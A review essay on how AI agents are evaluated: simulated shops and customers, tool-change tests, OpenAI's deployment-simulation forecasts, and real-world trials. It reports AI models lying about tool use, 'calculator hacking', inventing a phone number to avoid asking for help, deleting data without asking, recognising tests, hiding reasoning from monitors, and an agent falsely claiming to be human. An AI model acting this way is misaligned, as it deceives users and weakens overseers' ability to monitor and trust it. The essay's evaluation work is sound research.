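w = b × √F × min(1, q/5) × (p/r)^(−ε) × E,

where b is the product's basic popularity there, F is how full the machine is, q is the number of units on the shelf, p is the price, r is the reference price, ε is price sensitivity and E covers weather and holidays. A product with three units left has 60% of its usual attraction. Each purchase goes to a product in proportion to its score, and a more attractive machine sells more in total, though with diminishing returns. The agent doesn't see these values and has to infer demand from its sales.

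The popularity values come from six months of records of 220,128 items sold by 99 real machines. To check the model, Shi and colleagues fitted it to earlier records and simulated the next eight weeks for 67 machines. Simulated total sales were within 0.7% of the real figure because errors for individual machines and weeks largely cancelled out. Added up without cancelling, those errors came to 47% of actual sales, which was better than the 56% from assuming that each machine would repeat its average for the previous four weeks.

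The check also left out prices. Shi and colleagues set price sensitivity themselves, at 2.4 to 3.5 depending on the type of site, so a 10% price rise cuts a product's attraction by 20% to 28%. If real customers care less about price than this, the simulator's scores are too low for agents that charge more. AutoVend is therefore stronger evidence of how well agents choose and stock products than of how well they price them.

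Shi and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and four of them did worse than a simple rule-based program for controlling stock. The agents sometimes improved one measure, such as product availability, but inventory and restocking costs cancelled out the benefit. They also had trouble using feedback from earlier sales to make better decisions. A shop that found the same result in its own simulator could reasonably choose the rule-based program over an agent.

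### When the world changes during the work

In Business Arena and AutoVend, the world changes whether or not the agent acts, but only after the agent ends its day. Meta's Gaia2, a 2025 benchmark, takes place on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. Its clock keeps running while the model thinks, so events such as a reply from a friend can arrive before the model has finished. The benchmark measures, among other things, whether an agent revises its plan after such an event and whether it acts on time. The shop's agent would face the same problem if a customer cancelled her refund request while it was still checking the order.

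Tools can change too, and Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that learn with a fixed set of tools can cope when that happens. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 6,050 simple tasks about places and calculations. One version learned by imitating worked examples (supervised fine-tuning), and another by trial and error with rewards for correct answers (reinforcement learning). Both scored nearly perfectly when the tools were the same as in training.

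The researchers then changed one thing at a time. They replaced a tool's name with a random code, or kept a familiar name but changed the description to forbid using the tool. They made a tool return an error, or return nothing without explanation. In one test, a calculation tool that used to multiply by 0.5 now multiplied by 0.1, and its description explained this. Some other tasks became impossible, and the right response was to refuse. On one of the measures, an agent's score falls each time it repeats a call that no longer works. The score is e^(−(n−1)), where n is the number of failed attempts, so an agent scores 1 if it gives up after one, 0.37 after two and 0.14 after three.

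Both versions got worse. The one trained on examples tended to follow memorised sequences and rely on tool names. The one trained with rewards understood tool descriptions better but was poor at recognising impossible tasks. Lv and colleagues attribute this to rewards that favour reaching an answer. They propose adding faulty results and altered names to the training examples.

The experiment shows that an agent can perform almost perfectly with fixed tools and still have serious weaknesses when the tools change. It can't show how large those weaknesses are in current leading models, which are far bigger than the one Lv and colleagues trained and have seen many more tools. The shop can test its own agent by making the same changes in a sandbox, such as having the order lookup return an empty result. If the agent concludes that the customer never bought the lamp, it will refuse valid refunds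 whenever the order system has a fault. Evaluators who replay recorded coding sessions need to take similar care, because they often have to simulate the tools' responses.

### Simulated users

A customer-service test also needs customers. Hiring people for every run is slow and expensive, so evaluators usually have a language model play the customer. In τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail service, the simulated customer receives written instructions, for example to return two items and ask about a third, and talks to the agent until the matter is finished. An automatic check then compares the final database with the expected one.

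In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulated user affects an agent's success rate. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two evaluators who used different simulated customers could easily mistake this gap of almost 9 points for a difference between agents.

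The researchers then asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customers. They used 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, which were based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the hardest tasks, which it had always failed with the simulated user. On moderately difficult tasks, its success rate was 60% with the simulated user and 39.0% with people.

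Seshadri and colleagues summarise such gaps with a calibration error,

w₁|h₁ − s₁| + w₂|h₂ − s₂| + … + w₆|h₆ − s₆|,

where h is the success rate with people at each level of difficulty, s is the rate with simulated users and w is that level's share of the human attempts. For the Americans it was 15.1 points. The overall success rates hide most of this error. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with people, and the average across the six levels in simulation was 50%, so an evaluator who compared only the totals would see a gap of about 5 points.

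Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may be due to luck. Some tasks that fail all five runs have a modest chance of success and would do better in five more, even with the same simulated user. Luck can't easily explain the results on the moderate tasks, because it would be unlikely to pull their success rate so far below the average for the whole set. But with three tasks per level, one unusual task could have a large effect.

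The simulated users represented some people worse than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among participants aged 55 and over, the difference in success was almost 19 points, although only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

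Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger check, comparing 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 airline and retail tasks. They scored each simulated user from 0 to 100 by averaging six measures of how closely it matched people. Four measures cover behaviour: style, how much information the user gives at once, how it asks for clarification and how it reacts to mistakes. The other two cover the agent's success rate and the user's ratings of the service. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 when one group of people was scored against another.

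The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave complete information early, seldom seemed unsure, and quietly changed course when the agent made an error that people would have objected to. This made the agent's work easier, so it succeeded more often than it did with people. The simulated users also rated the service too highly. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, and four models trained to imitate people or play roles all scored well below the best general-purpose models.

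A simulated user can produce fairly realistic success rates without talking like a real customer. When GPT-4o played the customer, it scored 31.5 for style, while people scored 87.4. But the agent's success rates with GPT-4o differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 points across levels of difficulty, little more than the 8.1-point difference between groups of people. An evaluator who only wants to know how often the agent completes a task may be able to use such a simulated user, but it would be useless for testing whether the agent stays calm when someone is rude.

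The people in both studies were also acting, following written instructions with no money at stake, so real customers may differ from them too. The shop's own correspondence is better evidence. The shop could count how often real customers include an order number in their first message and adjust the simulated customers to match.

Better scoring can't repair a bad simulation. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that even perfect agreement between judges doesn't make a test valid if the conversations they judge are distorted. Caban also suggests a rough upper limit on a test's validity, which is the validity of its tasks, simulation and judging multiplied together. Values of 70%, 80% and 75% would give a limit of 42%. This is a useful warning, but the calculation is too simple because errors can also cancel out. In the airline test mentioned earlier, mistakes by simulated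 users made agents look worse, while the cooperative users that Zhou and colleagues studied made them look better.

### Realism, control and what to conclude

Testing an agent in a live business from the start would avoid many of these problems but create others. Pan and colleagues point out that errors there can waste real money or mislead real customers, and that evaluators cannot keep the market constant while they test a second model. In a simulator, the evaluator can give every model the same tariffs and competitors, and can see the true demand that the agent has to guess.

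Each realistic feature makes it harder to use some of the control that a simulation gives researchers. If an agent in Business Arena loses money, the cause could be a bad supplier, a tariff, a competitor's discount or a wrong price set weeks before, and Pan and colleagues needed special software to trace losses to decisions. Lv and colleagues used far more artificial tasks, which let them attribute a fall in performance to a change they had made in a tool's name.

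An evaluator can also run deliberately bad strategies in the simulator. Pan and colleagues compared proper use of the arena's features with neglect and misuse, to make sure that high scores required good management. This precaution takes little work and catches serious mistakes. Caban reports that agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in one airline test. The shop should try an agent that never replies and one that refunds everybody, because a good score for either would mean the scoring is wrong.

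How much a simulator's faults matter depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. A simulator that overstates every agent's drink sales by 20% may still show which of two agents runs the better business. The comparison becomes misleading if the fault helps one agent more than the other. For example, simulated suppliers that believe any quote give an advantage to agents that lie, and a published demand formula may help only the agents that remember it.

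A forecast also needs the levels to be right. If the shop wants to predict the share of refund cases its agent will settle correctly, simulated customers who are too helpful will make the prediction wrong, even if they are equally helpful to every agent. The shop should correct the forecast with a sample of conversations between the agent and real people. A forecast of profit would also need evidence about how customers respond to prices, which AutoVend's sales records didn't provide.

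Realism matters least when the evaluator is looking for faults. The delivery email in Vending-Bench was an odd detail, but it showed that several models could turn a short delay into a crisis, and a developer can fix that without knowing how often real deliveries are late. A test that finds no faults is harder to interpret. If the simulated customers never change their minds, the agent may handle all of them correctly and still pay a real customer a refund after they have withdrawn the request.

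## Replaying recorded use to forecast behaviour

A company that already runs an AI service has records of what its users wrote, so it doesn't have to simulate them. It can delete the old model's last reply from a recorded conversation, have a new model write a replacement, and check the new reply for faults. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Repeating it across a large random sample of conversations gives a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with what happened.

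### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose people are using GPT-5.2 and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave. OpenAI randomly samples user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations with users who allow their data to be used to improve its models. Software removes account identifiers and other identifying details. For each message, OpenAI keeps the conversation through that message, discards the rest, and has GPT-5.4 write the next reply.

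An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the researchers' list. The researchers add any important ones and finalise the grading instructions for every item. A grader model, GPT-5 Thinking, applies those instructions to the new replies, and the share it flags is the forecast. After the release, the same grader judges a sample of GPT-5.4's real replies.

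If r(X→Y) is the rate of a misbehaviour when model X replies to conversations recorded with model Y, and r(X) is X's rate in real use, the method relies on the approximation

r(5.4→5.2) ≈ r(5.4).

Using one grader for both rates makes them comparable, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 adds 10 per 100,000 to both the forecast and the outcome. The two could then agree closely even if the model never misbehaved. The comparison therefore tests how well OpenAI can predict its grader's count, and the grader needs to be checked separately. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

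The sample also excludes business accounts, software that developers build on OpenAI's models, temporary chats, and any conversation with an attached file. A forecast based on this sample doesn't cover, for example, someone who uploads a contract and asks what it means.

### The forecasts and the outcomes

The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content that OpenAI disallows, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine include deceiving the user and claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done.

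The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers pre-registered the categories, forecasts and scoring rules, filing them publicly before seeing the results. They filed the first version on March 6, 2026, before the release. After making the replay more realistic, they filed new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Nobody could have fitted the published forecasts to the results, but OpenAI did not have them when it decided to release the model.

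OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures error by dividing the larger of the forecast and the real rate by the smaller. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both off by a factor of 1.5. The median error was also a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. A selection of the GPT-5.4 results shows how much the forecasts varied in accuracy.

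| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

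Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with two baselines, since a forecasting method is worth using only if it beats those that need fewer resources. One baseline was Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing test, which consists of real conversations that led earlier models to misbehave and covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. Across the three releases, rates in these categories changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times.

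The other baseline simply assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation did not beat it overall. The registered scoring rule was

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of flagged replies among N. A lower score is better, because it means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Common misbehaviours dominate this average. The simulation did far better than the baseline on lying about tools, and lost that advantage on made-up facts.

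Williams and colleagues point out that in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation was closer to the real rate than the previous rate was. These categories matter most, but before the release a developer has only the forecast and can't tell which they are. In five categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was less than half or more than double GPT-5.2's rate. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in three of them. In the other two, made-up facts and calculator hacking, the forecast was for a steep fall, but the rate rose.

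After seeing the outcomes, the researchers also found two mistakes in their registered figures, both of which favoured the simulation. One weakened the Challenging Prompts baseline, and the other put GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts at 74 instead of 267.7. With the corrections, the simulation was still closer than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories for GPT-5.4 (p = 0.047), but the researchers no longer count this as a confirmed prediction.

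### Finding a misbehaviour nobody had listed

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. It is the only new kind of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT conversations from the period. The researchers' audit later found it in a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have known about it before the actual release.

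A test built around known faults would probably have missed calculator hacking, because nobody would have written a question to provoke it. Still, this is a single retrospective success with a fairly common behaviour. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that none occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies, assuming their audit detects anything that appears at least ten times in 700,000.

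Detecting a behaviour and estimating its rate are separate problems. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which occurred at 21 times the predicted rate.

### Unfaithful replays and changed conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in ChatGPT, or because people's conversations have changed since OpenAI recorded them. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran a further replay after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversations recorded with GPT-5.4 itself. The error in the forecast is then the product of two ratios:

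r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first bracket isolates the change in what people wrote, because the model and the replay software are the same. The second isolates the effect of the replay, because the conversations come from the same release. Suppose a misbehaviour occurs 40 times in 100,000 replies, the replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 10, and the replay of the older conversations gives 20. The replay cuts the rate to a quarter, the older conversations double it, and the forecast is half the true rate. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast's total error is smaller than the error from the replay alone.

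The largest errors came mainly from unfaithful replay. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed too much from ChatGPT's, and have since changed it. This is encouraging because a company can fix its software, whereas it has no control over what its users write.

A company can measure the replay error before the next release, since it needs only the current model and its recorded conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that the median error for GPT-5.5 was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be chance. To reduce the effect of such errors, OpenAI compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new family, with a simulation of GPT-5.5. As with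 simulated businesses, this works only if the simulation's faults affect both models about equally. They may not if the new model searches the web more often and the replay handles searches badly.

Changes in what people write may also be easier to limit than the study's figures suggest. Some rates varied more from week to week under one model than between models, although OpenAI's adjustments to the models' instructions complicate the comparison. Williams and colleagues drew conversations from a long period, and now think the most recent ones might have worked better.

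The method's main attraction is that outsiders could hold a developer to its forecasts. So far this has happened less than the June paper proposed. OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay software, and it said it would prioritise such checks in future. The safety and alignment sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) contain a forecast for coding agents inside the company but none for ChatGPT.

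### Coding agents and simulated tools

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because each step depends on what the tools returned. A coding agent might run hundreds of commands, and the files it worked on have usually changed by the time of the replay. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with the coding agent Codex, and replayed sessions recorded with GPT-5.4 to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.5. The tool simulator, itself based on GPT-5.4, had four aids:

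- the original session, so that it could return the original result if the new model ran the same command
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a closed container where it could run commands
- a database of past commands and the responses to them
- read-only access to network services

The simulator can also use the original session to reproduce failures, such as a brief service outage. This matters because agents often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly. The original session becomes less useful as the new model's actions diverge from the old one's.

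To measure realism, the researchers gave a discriminator, also based on GPT-5.4, a real continuation of a session and a simulated one, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A result near 50% could also mean that the discriminator is bad at telling simulated sessions from real ones. In OpenAI's later tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and mistook simulated sessions for real ones 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The simulator's output was at least somewhat easier to recognise in these tests, but they used different models and sessions, so the figures don't show that the simulator got worse.

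Comparing simulated and real rates of misbehaviour gives better evidence. OpenAI reported that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were just about within the margin of error of the real ones. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that severe misbehaviour would be more frequent than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' use. Severe misbehaviour here means an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

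The simulation for GPT-6 Astra covered 54,218 coding tasks. OpenAI counted 34 severe cases (0.063% of tasks), compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The difference is too large to be chance, but part of it could come from the measurement. The monitor judges misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than its predecessor's. Astra also showed more signs of recognising the replay as a test. Deleting someone's data is visible in the commands whatever the model writes beforehand, so the monitoring problem is probably smaller for such actions than for deception. The problem may be growing, since Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. He expects such monitoring to lose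 most of its value in the cases that matter.

### Rare failures, later messages and new uses

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no cases. By the 3/n rule, finding no cases in a sample that size rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 67,000. A disaster that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

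A developer can improve these odds by replaying more of the conversations that seem risky and reweighting the results, as the shop could with its hard cases. This works only if the old conversations include situations in which the new model could fail. The lowest failure rate that replay can rule out is much higher for a small business. A shop with 1,000 cases a month has 12,000 in a year, so even if a new model handled all of them without failing, its failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 4,000.

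Each replay also covers only one reply. Suppose the shop's old agent refunded a cracked lamp at once, and the new one asks for a photograph. The recorded customer never received that request, so the shop can't tell whether she would have sent a photograph, lost her temper or given up. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. Their categories are mostly faults that a grader can see in one reply, so the result is weak evidence about mistakes that build up over weeks.

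Another complication is that the old model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation. A new model that would have started by asking a clarifying question must instead continue a conversation in which the old model guessed what the user meant.

People also change how they use a model when it improves. Someone who learns that the new version can handle a whole tax return will stop asking it about single boxes on the form, and the old conversations contain few requests for whole returns. The remaining 2.5-fold error suggests that such changes were modest between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released about three months apart. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same after a sudden change in what a model can do. For example, if the shop's old agent could only answer questions and the new one can pay refunds, the old records contain no refunds to replay.

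### Public conversations for outside auditors

Only the developer has its users' conversations, so an outside auditor needs a substitute. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) created one, WildChat, by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their conversations collected. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024.

Williams and colleagues took 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time. That is better than guessing, but an auditor who relied on one such comparison would often be wrong.

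Auditors usually can't read a model's reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect varied by category. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled in a companion analysis with two more models.

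The type of conversation mattered more than its age. GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking on WildChat at about the same rate as in real use, although people had written the messages more than a year before the model existed. But in the six categories that concern work agents do, such as using tools or reporting on finished tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a greeting.

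Public data also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for probing serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, and their ranking on the WildChat prompts was almost identical to their Petri ranking (a correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether the rankings agree because ordinary conversations reveal something about serious risks or because common faults, such as made-up facts, drive both. The judge could also have favoured OpenAI's models, although another OpenAI model used as the judge produced nearly the same order.

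The 2.44-times figure applies only to OpenAI's models, because only OpenAI has compared WildChat forecasts with its private records. WildChat may suit those models unusually well, since its conversations are with ChatGPT. An auditor could use it to compare ordinary chatbots, with some caution about models from other companies. To forecast how often the shop's agent will mishandle a refund, the auditor would need the shop's own correspondence and a simulated version of its payment service.

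## Trials in the real world

Replay works only for tasks that people have already given to an AI system. To find out whether an agent can do something new, such as getting an app into Apple's App Store, an evaluator can give it the real task and watch what happens. Kapoor and colleagues call such trials open-world evaluations in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, published as an essay in April 2026 and as a paper in May. The group also started CRUX, a project to run them regularly.

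### What counts as an open-world evaluation

Kapoor and colleagues define these trials loosely, using five criteria.

| Criterion | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A sandbox | Live users, services or platforms |
| Length | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work |
| Number of tasks | Dozens or hundreds | One or a few |
| Human intervention | Only to set up the test | Help with obstacles that have little to do with the ability under test |
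| Method of judging | An average score | Mainly a close reading of what the agent did |

A trial doesn't have to meet all five criteria. The group's survey includes some that took place in a sandbox. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the video game Pokémon Red and got stuck for nearly 80 hours. In another, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. Both count because each was a single long task, people could step in, and the evaluators judged the agent by studying its behaviour. Someone who wants evidence about real use should therefore check the first criterion separately.

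The compiler also shows why evaluators need to state what they are measuring. It cost about $20,000 and could compile the Linux kernel, which is good evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-specified task. But users complained that it couldn't compile a simple "hello world" program without extra setup. Enthusiasts and critics disagreed sharply, largely because enthusiasts compared the compiler with what agents could do before, while critics compared it with professional software.

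### An app for the App Store

In the first CRUX trial, in early 2026, the team asked an agent to build and publish a simple iPhone app. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. The team kept the app simple because they were more interested in the publishing process, which requires digital certificates, a privacy policy on a public web page, screenshots and questionnaires, and may involve objections from Apple's reviewers.

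The agent controlled a virtual Mac with administrator rights and had accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. A person set up the Apple account and approved the final release, because Apple's rules require it. The team first used two dry runs to fix faults in the harness, stopping both before submission to avoid wasting Apple's time. Setup took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model fees.

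In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on development and submission and the rest on checking every five minutes whether Apple had decided. Partway through, the agent, unprompted, handed these checks to sub-agents and started keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost $8,400.

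People had to step in five times. Four of these interventions were due to Apple's rules or technical problems, such as a harness crash. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent couldn't find login details that the team had already given it. The agent also entered a fictional phone number in Apple's form instead of asking for the real one, a mistake that nobody noticed at the time. The team had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number.

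Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing and one of its App Store screenshots has obvious formatting errors, so the approval is weak evidence of quality. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the trial didn't test how the agent would respond to a rejection.

The team warned Apple four weeks before publishing its results, because spammers might soon use agents to submit thousands of apps. One success is enough to justify that warning, though it is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%. But at $25 an attempt, a spammer with even a 5% success rate would pay about $500 per approved app, plus the cost of checking on submissions and completing the steps that Apple requires a human to do. A business that needs to publish one app by a certain date would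 want a much higher success rate.

### Two unpublished research papers

Several AI developers want agents to do AI research, but this is hard to test. A benchmark can measure whether an agent made a program faster, but not whether the agent recognised that an idea had failed and found a better one. Conference reviewers can judge a whole paper, but their verdicts vary. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

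In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (August 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tried a third method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the main research questions from two papers that were not yet public, then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results as if reviewing them for a conference. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

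One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The other was how to build an alarm that sounds when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate because the data have changed. Claude Opus 4.8, again in OpenClaw, had six days for each question, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 in API credits to pay for use of the model. It also had rented computing power for experiments, web access, and several AI tools that could review its drafts.

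| Reviewers' scores | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did the engineering well. They repaired faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce their results. Of 11 collaborators who made predictions on this point before the trial, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the poor papers to five failures:

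- The agents misjudged what a publishable paper requires. They relied on small or artificial datasets, and the agent working on personality traits planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5.
- They responded to criticism without creativity. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, but they mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.
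- They didn't backtrack far enough. The agent working on the alarm rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time defending a negative result.
- They had a poor sense of time and money. Both left more than half of their API credits unspent, and one declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its own reviewer.
- They drifted away from their instructions. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without a review.

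The team repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness. This agent improved on the first trial by using a real dataset in which conditions had changed, but it also contributed nothing new. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

The repeat helps address the concern that session restarts may have caused the failures in the main trial. A bug in OpenClaw forced the harness to restart the agent's session 14 times in one run and 5 times in the other, and each restart lost some of the agent's context. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this made little difference, because both runs failed in much the same way despite the different number of restarts. Two runs on different questions are weak evidence for that, and lost context could easily make an agent forget its instructions. Nearly all the failures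 recurred in the repeat, which used a different harness, and this is stronger evidence.

The grading is harder to defend. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Some of the core team are also known, as they acknowledge, for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. A few of the faults are matters of fact, such as breaking the page limit and having no figures in the main text of the personality paper, when the original paper had 15. The agents' AI reviewers also raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, though they had no good paper to judge and might have rejected one too.

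In a stronger design, outside experts would grade the agents' papers alongside work that people had done in the same six days, without knowing which was which. The original authors had months, so the trial doesn't show how the agents compare with researchers under the same deadline. But lack of time was probably not the main problem, since the Opus agents stopped early.

Both models now have successors. The team planned follow-ups with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but apparently had not published any by early December 2026. OpenAI has since introduced a new way for Codex to save and retrieve information during long sessions, which might reduce instruction drift.

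Two studies from October 2026 give more recent but less direct evidence. In *Into the Unknown* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers, in directions that the original authors had chosen. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that none of the 135 submissions from nine agents passed all three stages of grading, and only 21 passed the first, which checks matters such as whether reported numbers match the recorded results. A submission fails a stage if it fails any single item in it.

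In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI reviewers rated five agent-written papers. Gemini 4 Argon judged all five good enough for a workshop, which is smaller and less selective than a main conference. Neither reviewer clearly recommended any of them for a main conference. Both gave high marks for correctness and lower ones for novelty, similar to the human experts' view that the engineering was better than the research. AI models did the grading in both October studies, so neither study is a substitute for repeating the work with expert reviewers.

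### From an office shop to a store in San Francisco

Running a business has no final deadline, so it tests whether an agent can keep working towards a goal for months. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the name Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. Anthropic told it to make a profit. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and answered customers through a workplace messaging service. It found suppliers for unusual requests, such as Dutch specialities, but lost money. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Claudius gave employees steep discounts when they pressed for them and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

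For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's manager. It also gave Claudius new tools, including payment links for collecting customers' money before ordering goods. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, and that the shop became profitable. Because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the management together, the result doesn't show which change helped most. The agent also remained easy to exploit. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal*, who had a Claudius machine in their office, talked it into giving away all its stock.

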